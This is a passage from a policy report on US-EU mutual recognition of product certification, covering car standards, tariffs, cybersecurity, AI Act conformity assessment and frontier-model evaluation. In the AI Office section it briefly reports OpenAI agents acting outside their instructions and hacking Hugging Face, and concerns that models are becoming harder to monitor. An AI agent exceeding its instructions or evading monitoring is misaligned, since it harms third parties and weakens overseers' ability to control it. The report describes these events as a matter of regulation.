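| Car standards | They "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition" | Neither side appears to have changed its law |
| Conformity assessment in more sectors | They "commit to facilitate" it | Neither side appears to have announced a new sector |
| Cybersecurity of radio equipment | The EU "reaffirms" that American bodies can certify it | In use, under rules that end in December 2027 |
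| Cybersecurity MRA | They "will commit to negotiate" one | Industry was still asking for a start in June 2026 |

The German Marshall Fund, an American think-tank, noted in its guide to the statement that the framework is not legally binding. The wording is weak even for a non-binding text. The two sides only intend to recognise each other's car standards, and on cybersecurity they promised to make a commitment later. They set no dates, did not name the regulators who would have to act, and included no way to suspend recognition if something went wrong. The 1998 agreement had dates, named regulators and a way to suspend recognition, but it still failed in half its sectors.

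The car pledge is nevertheless the most ambitious of the four. In it, the US and EU said they intended to accept each other's standards, something the 1998 treaty had expressly ruled out.

### Cars and the road-safety objections

Before the joint statement, nine organisations urged the EU not to follow Japan, which had reportedly agreed in July 2025 to admit American cars without its own safety tests (European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), *EU Must Not Follow Japan’s Lead on Vehicle Safety in Trade Talks*, 2025). When the statement appeared, Antonio Avenoso, director of ETSC, a Brussels non-profit, said that the EU had "waved the white flag on road safety" (ETSC, *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe’s roads*, 2025). The European Cyclists' Federation called the pledge a complete reversal of a promise that the Commission had made to campaigners (*European Commission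 reneges on road safety promises*, 2025).

Differences between EU and American rules support the groups' main argument. Since 2022 the EU's General Safety Regulation has been phasing in requirements for features such as automated emergency braking, lane-keeping assistance and systems that help drivers keep to the speed limit. American rules do not systematically require these, as the ETSC's *EU-US trade deal* (2025) points out. The EU also has pedestrian protection rules without a full American equivalent. Recognition would therefore let a carmaker sell cars in Europe without equipment that competitors approved under EU rules must fit.

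The number of deaths this would cause is harder to estimate. The Spokesman-Review, an American newspaper, reported estimates of 39,345 road deaths in the US in 2024 and about 19,800 in the EU, which has the larger population. Much of that gap comes from how far and how fast people drive, whether they drink beforehand and whether they wear seat belts, so it doesn't show the effect of the vehicle rules. The 2015 study handles such differences better, but it mostly concerned people inside the cars, and the campaigners worry as much about pedestrians and cyclists hit by large pick-up trucks. The number of deaths would also depend on how many such vehicles Europeans bought, which nobody seems to have estimated.

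A second objection was to letting carmakers certify their own cars. In October 2025 campaigners and cities wrote to EU policymakers that accepting such cars would leave accountability "up in the air" and weaken enforcement (ETSC (2025)). More than 75 organisations signed, along with cities including Paris, Brussels and Amsterdam, according to *EU must not accept lower US vehicle standards* by POLIS, a network of European cities. The signatories preferred the UN's Global Technical Regulations, under which governments write common rules first. They thought the US might take part, since it had shown interest in using these regulations for automated vehicles.

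That approach worked for ship equipment, but it is the slower one. The campaigners also wanted the EU to close a loophole that already lets in American pick-ups. Importers can have vehicles approved one at a time, and according to the letter, thousands of oversized pick-ups have entered this way without meeting core EU standards. The Commission was already working on tighter rules for this route.

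The Commission played down the pledge within days. Argus Media's *EU holds line on car CO2 goals ahead of US talks* (2025) reported that officials expected the talks to cover how authorities test and certify cars, not the EU's limits on carbon dioxide. Any change to the standards would need new EU legislation, approved by the European Parliament and the member governments. The US would face a similar obstacle, since imported cars must meet federal safety standards, which NHTSA can change only through formal rulemaking.

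EU law has not moved towards recognition since then. On 7 July 2026 the EU tightened its requirements, and all new cars must now have emergency brakes that detect pedestrians and cyclists (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). A year after the Turnberry deal, the European Commission's *EU-US trade deal* page described the car pledge only as "working together on car standards".

### Tariffs came first

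Putting the tariff promises into EU law was slow and took up most of the first year. Members of the European Parliament froze the legislation as President Trump repeatedly threatened new tariffs (Corlin, 2026, *Four things to know one year after the Turnberry agreement*). In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the tariffs he had imposed on trading partners in 2025 were illegal, and the White House replaced them using another legal basis. Trump then gave the EU until 4 July, the 250th anniversary of American independence, to finish the legislation or face a 25% tariff on cars and car parts (Huang, 2026, *EU fast-tracks US tariff deal, adds three Trump safeguards*).

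The Parliament and the member governments reached a political agreement on 20 May 2026. The Parliament voted for it on 16 June, the member governments gave final approval later that month, and the tariffs ended on 1 July. EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026) describes two regulations that remove the remaining duties on American industrial goods, ease access for some seafood and farm products, and extend the duty-free treatment of lobster. The Commission can act if imports surge, and the EU can suspend the benefits if the US breaks its commitments or discriminates against European business. The main regulation expires at the end of 2029. Neither regulation deals with standards, testing or certificates.

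The tariff cuts happened partly because they were simple. A parliament can abolish a duty with one vote, without engineers having to approve it first. President Trump could also make a credible threat with a deadline. Deadlines helped with drug inspections too, but the FDA had already agreed to the method and only had to finish the work. For car standards, the regulators have not even published a method for deciding what counts as equivalent.

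Attention then moved to other disputes. The EU wants lower American tariffs on about €150 billion of its exports, while Kroet and Pandiello (2026), in *Turnberry enters year two as EU-US trade talks move beyond tariffs*, expected the US to press for changes to EU technology rules. In August the US called on the EU to "deliver" on its non-tariff pledges, but the complaint concerned laws that make large firms responsible for environmental and social harm in their supply chains (CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026)). The US was pressing the EU on regulation, but it was not asking for easier product certification.

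The EU's promise in the deal to buy $750 billion of American energy by the end of 2028 may cause further trouble. A senior EU official expected the EU to exceed the target, but *One Year Since Turnberry* (Evenett, 2026) found from American customs data that deliveries between September 2025 and May 2026 were at about 41% of the necessary pace. Part of the difference is that the Commission also counts deals signed for later delivery.

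### Cybersecurity certificates

Of the four points, only the one on radio equipment builds on a working system, the 1998 telecoms annex. The EU's cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment came into force on 1 August 2025, three weeks before the statement. By confirming that American bodies could certify against them, the EU removed any doubt that the annex covered the new requirements. By 31 October 2025, the EU's database listed four American bodies as notified bodies for cybersecurity, according to CAICT's *The European Union and the United States announced a trade framework agreement*, a notice from a Chinese government research institute.

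This gain was modest and temporary. The Cyber Resilience Act, a broader EU law on the security of products with digital elements, will replace the radio rules on 11 December 2027, and the Commission has already issued the regulation that ends them on that date (CAICT's *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30*). The telecoms annex adapts when the rules for telecoms equipment change, so it may be possible to carry the American bodies over for radio products. The new law also applies to software and devices without radios, which the annex was never meant to cover.

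The promised cybersecurity agreement could fill that gap. In January 2024, before the trade deal, the two sides signed an action plan to work towards mutual recognition of cybersecurity requirements for connected consumer products (Digital Policy Alert, *Signed EU-US administrative Arrangement on Joint CyberSafe Products Action Plan*). But in June 2026 DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, was still calling on both governments to launch the work. Its paper *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* warned that without a track of its own the agreement might get lost in the wider talks on trade and digital policy.

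Its plan begins with testing bodies and leaves the rules for later. In the first phase, the two sides would choose some product categories and compare the requirements, the test methods and the documents each side expects. They would then decide which evidence, such as test reports and technical files, a company could use in both markets. They would also agree on how to accredit and supervise testing bodies and remove those that perform badly. Radio equipment would be the trial case. DIGITALEUROPE argues that even a failed trial would be useful because it would show where the requirements differ. Later phases could cover certification schemes for cloud services, for example, if the two sides could show that theirs were equivalent.

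This order of work is sensible and close to what the FDA did with Europe's existing audits. The harder problem is that the Cyber Resilience Act is compulsory and requires an outside check for some categories of product, while the American Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices. American makers would gain easier access to a compulsory European certificate, and European makers to a label they don't need. In electrical goods, European makers had more to gain, and the United States, which had little to gain, did not push to make that annex work.

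Political mistrust makes a start less likely. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026), which draws on workshops about transatlantic digital policy, argues that political rhetoric was holding back progress even on technical subjects, although the two sides were gradually moving closer on AI governance and children's online safety. For many European officials, the turning point was the White House's attempt in early 2026 to annex Greenland, a Danish territory. DIGITALEUROPE responded by asking for "institutional firebreaks" between the cybersecurity work and the wider disputes.

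Aviation offers some support for that idea. In 2009, while the US and EU were fighting at the WTO over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus, they concluded an agreement under which each side's aviation regulator accepts the other's airworthiness certifications. Chase and Pelkmans call an aeroplane "arguably the most regulated product on the market". But the aviation regulators were dealing with one industry and had examined each other's aircraft for years. On cybersecurity, the two sides have much less of that experience and would be building it during a much wider dispute.

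## Certificates for high-risk AI systems, 2021 to 2026

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act allows agreements with other countries on certificates for AI systems, but the US-EU joint statement of August 2025 included no commitments on them. The Act's rules for high-risk systems have not started to apply. Most of those systems need no outside certificate, so an agreement with the US would cover a small part of the market, mainly medical devices and some biometric systems.

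### How a company gets a high-risk system to market

Suppose an American company sells software that sorts job applications, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as a high-risk use. To sell it in France once the rules apply, the company (the "provider" in the Act) has to take six steps.

1. It decides whether the system is high-risk. The Act exempts a system with a limited role, such as a narrow procedural task, if it does not materially influence the decision. Software that ranks applicants would not qualify.
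2. It makes the system meet the Act's requirements. These cover risk management, the quality of training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the customer, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. It compiles a technical file that explains how the system works, how the company trained and tested it, and how the company will monitor it after sale.
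4. It sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data handling and reporting incidents.
5. It assesses itself. The Act's annex on this procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, tells the provider to check its quality system, compare the technical file with the requirements, and confirm that the design process matches the file.
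6. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (the maker's sign that a product meets EU rules) and registers the system in an EU database.

No outside body sees the file unless an authority later asks for it. The company must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes the company planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

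When the Act requires a notified body, the company prepares in the same way, but the body does the assessment. It audits the quality system and examines the technical file. It can get access to the training and test data, and it must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the company's. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model itself. A certificate lasts at most four years for the uses on the Act's list and five years for AI in regulated products, and the body keeps auditing the quality system during that time.

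Assessing a high-risk AI system calls for more judgement than testing a phone. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a figure, so two competent bodies could reach different verdicts on the same system. A regulator that accepted a foreign body's certificate would be relying on that body's judgement as well as its equipment.

### Which systems need an outside certificate

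The table combines the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the changes that the EU made in July 2026.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Is there a certificate to recognise? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice | The provider | No |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Only if it chooses a notified body |
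| Other biometrics | A notified body | Yes |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, where the Act requires an outside check | A public market surveillance authority | No private body is involved |
| AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices | Usually the product's notified body, which adds the AI requirements | Yes |
| AI in machinery | Whoever the machinery law requires | Not under the AI Act |

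The Commission can extend outside assessment to the uses in the first row without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Recognition could matter more if it does so, but a shortage of notified bodies makes an early extension unlikely.

The number of certificates for biometric systems depends on whether standards are ready when the rules start. If neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist by then, every provider of a biometric system on the high-risk list will need an outside assessment. In that case, American testing bodies would be most useful in the first few years, and less useful once companies can follow a complete set of standards and assess themselves.

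Some large American companies would use another route. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or the system is part of a very large online platform, the AI Office is usually responsible for any outside assessment. The Commission must have notified bodies designated under the Act do this work on its behalf. The law does not settle whether an American body working under an international agreement would be eligible.

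Jacobs and colleagues object that the AI Act ties the high-risk label for products to existing outside checks, which ignores the risks that AI itself adds. They point out that most custom-made medical devices don't need assessment by a notified body, even when their purpose would normally put them in a high-risk class. Custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient would therefore not be high-risk under the Act.

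The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the product group further. A product no longer counts if it needs an outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Most radio equipment seems to drop out, because makers can already assess its safety themselves. This matters for recognition because radio equipment is the main field in which American bodies already certify products for the EU.

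The amending law also exempts machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. An American certifier of industrial robots would therefore need a US-EU agreement on machinery, which European manufacturers were already requesting in 2023 for other reasons.

### Dates, standards and notified bodies

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for products. In its November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the European Commission reported that governments were late in designating authorities and assessment bodies, and that harmonised standards were missing. It proposed tying the new start dates to its own decision that standards and other tools were ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas,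 the Parliament and the member governments rejected that mechanism and chose fixed dates instead. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The rules apply to the listed uses, including biometrics |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing product notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules apply to AI in regulated products |
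| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply even if they were on sale earlier |

Other systems already on sale when the rules start do not have to comply until their design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully on the EU market before the deadline, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. An American company that enters the market early could therefore postpone the AI assessment, though probably not for long if it redesigns its software often.

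Late standards are the main cause of the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out that month and that the rest were still in development. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets the legal presumption of conformity only after the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to the standard, and only for the requirements that the standard covers. The October standard therefore can't help a company show that its training data or accuracy is good enough.

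The AI Act probably has very few notified bodies so far. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that designation could begin only after the EU and national governments had adopted further measures, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices. The association's members want an easier process, but the timing of the legislation supports their concern, since the codes that describe which types of AI a body may assess became law only in July 2026.

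Until the January 2028 deadline, the amending law lets a notified body for medical devices or another regulated product assess the AI in that product without a separate designation, provided that the authorities have already checked the body's independence and competence. Bodies that work under several product laws need to apply only once. Biometrics has no earlier product law and therefore no existing notified bodies.

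### What Article 39 allows

Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows bodies from a country "with which the Union has concluded an agreement" to do the work of notified bodies (European Commission, *Article 39*). They must either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". Even a qualified body has no right to be accepted, because the article states only that such bodies "may be authorised".

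The article does not describe the agreement it requires, but the recital that explains it refers to an agreement "to that extent" (European Commission, *Recital 127*). This most naturally means an agreement that covers these assessments. That makes it hard to defend a literal reading of the article, under which the 1998 treaty might be enough because the US and the EU never ended it. A new annex to that treaty could meet the condition, but a political statement like the one of August 2025 probably could not, because the EU normally uses "concluded" for binding agreements.

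The recital also cites the EU's duties under the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade. According to the recital, the Commission should "actively explore possible international instruments" and, in particular, pursue mutual recognition agreements. OSHA's law contained no such instruction. But a recital does not bind the Commission the way an article does, and the EU does not appear to have concluded an agreement under Article 39 with any country.

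Neither text covers who nominates the foreign bodies, how long the EU has to object to them or how it could suspend them. An agreement would have to settle these points because the Act's own procedure does not fit American bodies. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 29*, a body applies to the authority of the member state where it is established, and an American body has no such authority. NIST fills that role for radio equipment and would be the obvious choice. An agreement would also have to let NIST see the bodies' files, since the Act's secrecy rule makes an exception only for authorities in member states.

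The words "equivalent level of compliance" matter because of the requirements on the European Commission's *Article 31* page. The first is that a notified body must be established under the law of a member state. No body established in the US can meet that, so without the alternative Article 39 would be nearly useless. Other requirements could be met in a different legal form:

- *Independence.* The body and its key staff may not develop or sell high-risk AI systems, represent companies that do, or offer consultancy that conflicts with their assessments. An American body could accept the same limits by contract or as a condition of designation.
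- *Competence.* It needs permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and legal requirements. American accreditors could check this.
- *Insurance.* It needs liability cover unless a member state assumes the liability. An American policy might be equivalent if it covered claims from Europe.
- *Coordination.* It must take part in the notified bodies' joint work and keep up with European standards. An agreement could give American bodies a seat.

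Article 39's equivalence test applies only to the assessment body. The AI system must still meet the EU's requirements, so the article provides for a traditional agreement, like the one on radio equipment. The Act's separate procedure for equivalent rules covers only other EU product laws. By August 2027 the Commission must identify where those laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that companies need not meet both. Accepting American rules in the same way would need a different legal basis.

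Mutual recognition could reasonably start with accreditation. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European network of accreditors prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for product certifiers, for the AI Act's own outside assessment procedure. American accreditors already use that standard for radio certifiers. For AI in products, the preferred standard depends on the product law and the procedure, and is sometimes a standard for management system auditors or inspection bodies. A single accreditation for AI would therefore not be enough.

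### What the US has instead

The US has no general federal requirement to certify AI systems. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found that no federal laws or regulations applied to AI systems such as language models and agents. It describes a growing number of state measures, most of them about governments' own use of AI. Colorado's law requires private developers and users to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, but a task force was already revising it. Sector regulators still apply their own laws, as the FDA does to medical devices.

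New York City is an exception because its rules on who may assess hiring software are stricter than the EU's. Employers there may not use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. A French maker of recruitment software therefore needs an outside audit before New York employers can use its product, while an American maker can assess its own software for the French market. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. A provider could put the results in its EU technical file, but they would cover only part of what the Act requires, and they would describe American job applicants grouped by American categories.

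The main US federal reference is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For a loan-scoring tool, a company might *govern* by deciding who is responsible, *map* who could be harmed, *measure* error rates for different groups, and *manage* the worst problems before release. The framework is voluntary and has no pass mark, and NIST issues no certificates for it. A European regulator could use the company's records as evidence but would have no pass-or-fail result to accept.

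Politics may also make US and EU requirements diverge. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to check for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination.

Companies can choose to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI, published in December 2023. A private auditor checks whether the organisation has set objectives, assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and reviewed its own performance. Companies in the US and Europe hold these certificates, and worldwide arrangements between accreditors help customers trust them across borders without a treaty.

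An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation, so it does not show that a particular product meets the EU AI Act. The company also sets many of its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of people outside the company. The European standards bodies wrote a separate quality management standard for AI providers. For medical devices, by contrast, the FDA moved to an international standard that Europe already used. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should find the European standard easier to meet but will have to do further work.

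### The joint roadmap of 2022

To bring their approaches closer, the US and the EU published a joint roadmap through the Trade and Technology Council in December 2022 on tools for evaluating trustworthy AI and managing its risks. It covered shared terms, cooperation on international standards and measurement tools, and joint tracking of AI risks. The roadmap did not commit either side to accept the other's tests, and the work began before there were any AI certificates to accept.

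The council's clearest result was a shared vocabulary for AI. Expert groups published definitions of 65 terms in May 2023 and a second edition in April 2024, around the time of the council's last ministerial meeting, in Leuven. Two laboratories can't compare results on "robustness" if they mean different things by it. But the definitions did not bind the writers of the European standards, and the US and EU never agreed on test methods or on how to judge testing bodies. The council does not appear to have met since President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

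Transatlantic AI rules drew new interest in late 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a press report that the EU was renewing its push for a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. EU officials were working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and were concerned about dangerous incidents involving the most capable models. Certificates for hiring software or medical scanners are a separate matter that interests far fewer people.

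### A diagnostic device sold in Germany

Suppose a company in Boston makes software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. The FDA has cleared it through a 510(k) notification, the usual route for AI devices in the US. The company starts selling it in Germany in late 2028, after the AI Act's rules for products have taken effect. EU device law generally requires diagnostic software to have a certificate from a notified body, which may be in any EU country. Because the software needs this certificate, it is also a high-risk AI system under the AI Act.

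| Check | What the company has from the US | What it needs for Germany | Can it reuse the US result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the device | The FDA's finding that it is substantially equivalent to a device on sale | A notified body's assessment under EU device law | No |
| Company audit | An FDA inspection, or a report from the single audit programme | An audit by the notified body | Partly: one auditor may cover both in a combined visit |
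| Software and risk management tests | Reports against international standards | Evidence on the same subjects | Largely, as evidence |
| Clinical evidence | A study, perhaps mostly of American patients | Evidence that the device works for its intended patients in Europe | Partly: it may need European data |
| Data quality, logs and human oversight | Some documents from the FDA review | An assessment against the AI Act | The documents, but no verdict |
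| AI quality system | Perhaps an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An assessment against the AI Act, which the body can combine with the device audit | Only as supporting evidence |
| Cybersecurity | Test reports and the FDA's review | An assessment under device law and the AI Act | The test reports, but not the FDA's conclusion |
| Planned updates | A change plan that the FDA has authorised | Approval of planned changes by the notified body | The plan, but each side decides |
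| Declaration, CE mark and registration | Nothing equivalent | All three, and a representative in the EU | No |

The company can reuse much of its evidence, but none of the FDA's decisions. Reusing evidence needs no treaty, since a notified body can already read an American test report and decide how much weight to give it. The company would probably save the most by planning its studies for both regulators from the start, for example by including patients from German hospitals.

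An agreement under Article 39 could let an American body do the AI part of the assessment, but this company would still need a European notified body for the device itself. To help this company much, an agreement would have to cover both laws, which means reviving the kind of arrangement that lapsed for medical devices after 2003.

The July 2026 changes make the assessment somewhat more demanding. Before then, Jacobs and colleagues had found that many product procedures did not include an audit of the quality system, although it is central to the AI Act's own procedures. The amended text requires the product assessment to cover the AI quality system and adds continuing surveillance. An American body would therefore need staff who can audit an AI company over several years, as well as staff who can review one device.

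A German company that sells similar software in Boston needs FDA clearance too, but no separate AI certificate, so an agreement on AI certificates would not help it.

### Electrical safety with the roles reversed

The EU has stricter checks than the US on high-risk AI before sale, so American exporters would benefit from an agreement to accept each other's certificates. European exporters already have about as much access to the US market as such an agreement could offer. This differs from electrical goods, where the US had the stricter checks and European exporters stood to gain from an agreement.

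The EU might still agree. Its lawmakers asked for agreements of this kind, and Article 39 does not require the other side to offer anything in return. The EU is also short of notified bodies, just as the FDA was short of inspectors when it accepted European drug inspections. But European governments might reasonably ask why their exporters should get nothing. They could seek a concession elsewhere, such as easier access for electrical goods, but that would risk the same delays as in the 1998 package.

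It is less clear that American companies would press for an agreement. Like the American boatbuilders who ignored the boats annex, they have another way to get European certificates. An AI provider can hire a European notified body directly, send it the technical file electronically and give it remote access to the system, without shipping samples. American certifiers can also set up a company in an EU member state and apply to become notified bodies.

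The best argument for recognising American certification bodies is that European ones will probably have a queue. If few European bodies are ready when the biometrics rules start in December 2027, companies without a certificate will have to stay off the EU market, and extra assessors in the US would shorten the wait. But an agreement takes years to negotiate, and American bodies would then need to be designated, so they might not start work until the shortage had eased.

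## Who evaluates frontier models on each side, 2023 to 2026

Neither the EU nor the US issues certificates for frontier models, so neither has any for the other to accept. Both have evaluations, but they differ in who runs them, what they look for and who may read the results. The EU requires testing by law and has published much of how it plans to carry out its checks. The US federal government tests models by agreement with the companies and keeps its newest rules for this testing secret.

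### The duties in EU law

Article 55 of the AI Act, which began to apply in August 2025, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. No public body has to test the model before release. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

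The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by independent experts, describes how companies can meet the AI Act's requirements. Companies may sign it to show that they comply. The Commission says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies covered by Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

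The drafters changed their minds about outside testing. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes the first draft, which would have had companies arrange independent tests before release, for example by the AI Office and third parties. A think tank called interface wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified evaluator. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators.

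The final Code kept outside testing as the default but added a second exemption. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company can skip the external evaluator if it can't find a qualified one, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The company makes this comparison itself, based partly on similar benchmark scores. The exemption is sensible for a minor update, but two models with similar scores can behave differently under attacks on their safeguards.

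The Code also asks companies to give evaluators appropriate access but doesn't settle what counts as appropriate. An evaluator with only a customer's access may miss a dangerous ability because the model refuses requests that would reveal it. Deeper access makes findings more reliable but gives more people the chance to leak or steal the model.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either because a company's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. Fines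 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A scientific panel of independent experts supports the AI Office and can alert it to risks. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, commented on the draft enforcement rules. It called the proposed five-year limit for imposing fines appropriate and asked the Commission to tighten the criteria for the independence and competence of appointed experts.

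In the first known use of these powers against American companies, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where the EU was affected and what they changed afterwards, according to Uuk. In one such incident, OpenAI agents acting outside their instructions hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

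Requests for information are the mildest of the AI Office's powers, and it does not appear to have announced an evaluation of its own. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Under any agreement with the US, an office that couldn't check a result would have to trust the evaluator.

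### Who may be an external evaluator

In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for judging external evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, describes a system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the subject, such as biological weapons or hacking, and have the skill to test for it. They should also be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

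This kind of scoring serves some of the same purposes as accreditation for radio laboratories, but so far there is no accreditor, international standard or public list of approved bodies. The participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. Independence is difficult in a small field, where an evaluator may depend on a few developers for most of its income and access. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

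### CAISI and its agreements

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and that autumn it and its British counterpart jointly tested a model from each company. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Secretary also told it to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI is the most obvious American partner for the EU's AI Office, but it has instructions to resist some of what that office does.

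In May 2026, CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before release. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot require a laboratory to submit a model or stop a release. Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) argues that serious laboratories can no longer ignore CAISI, which may be true as a matter of prudence.

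CAISI also tests publicly downloadable models whose makers have signed no agreement with it. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American models it tested. A European regulator could read that report and question its method. It is much less clear how much CAISI may publish about American models it tests under agreement.

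### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and combine unknown software flaws. The White House then drafted an executive order requiring a 90-day review before release, but President Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because the order might reduce America's lead, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. He signed a narrower order on 2 June.

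The text is public in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and is a "covered frontier model".
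3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval. It is also much narrower than the EU's Code, under which companies are expected to consider four subjects: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; harmful manipulation; and cyberattacks. An NSA finding would cover only cyberattacks, even if the AI Office could read it.

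The order gives CAISI no named role and includes the Commerce Department only as a consulted agency, through the head of NIST. CAISI's own agreements continue separately, so a European official discussing American testing would have to deal with both CAISI, a civilian centre that publishes some of its work, and an intelligence agency that publishes almost none.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps to set the threshold and applies it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as assessors and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. European regulators could not object that these centres depend on developers for money, but they might object that the centres depend on the Defense Department.

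### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Fable 5, released three days earlier, was a version of Mythos with safeguards for public use. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and cited claims that users could override the safeguards. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable returned at the end of the month.

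The EU had been negotiating access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. On 17 June, Commission President von der Leyen told G7 and technology leaders that it was in both sides' interest for people and companies to use the best models safely (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*).

The episode also exposed a conflict between the two legal systems. EU staff are foreign persons under American export rules. If the AI Office had demanded access to Fable during those 18 days, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to comply. The AI Office can keep a model off the European market if a company refuses access, but it can't make the Commerce Department grant a licence. Any agreement on evaluations would need US export-control officials to promise that European evaluators can keep working when the US restricts a model.

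On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis company RANE, reports that OpenAI did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July.

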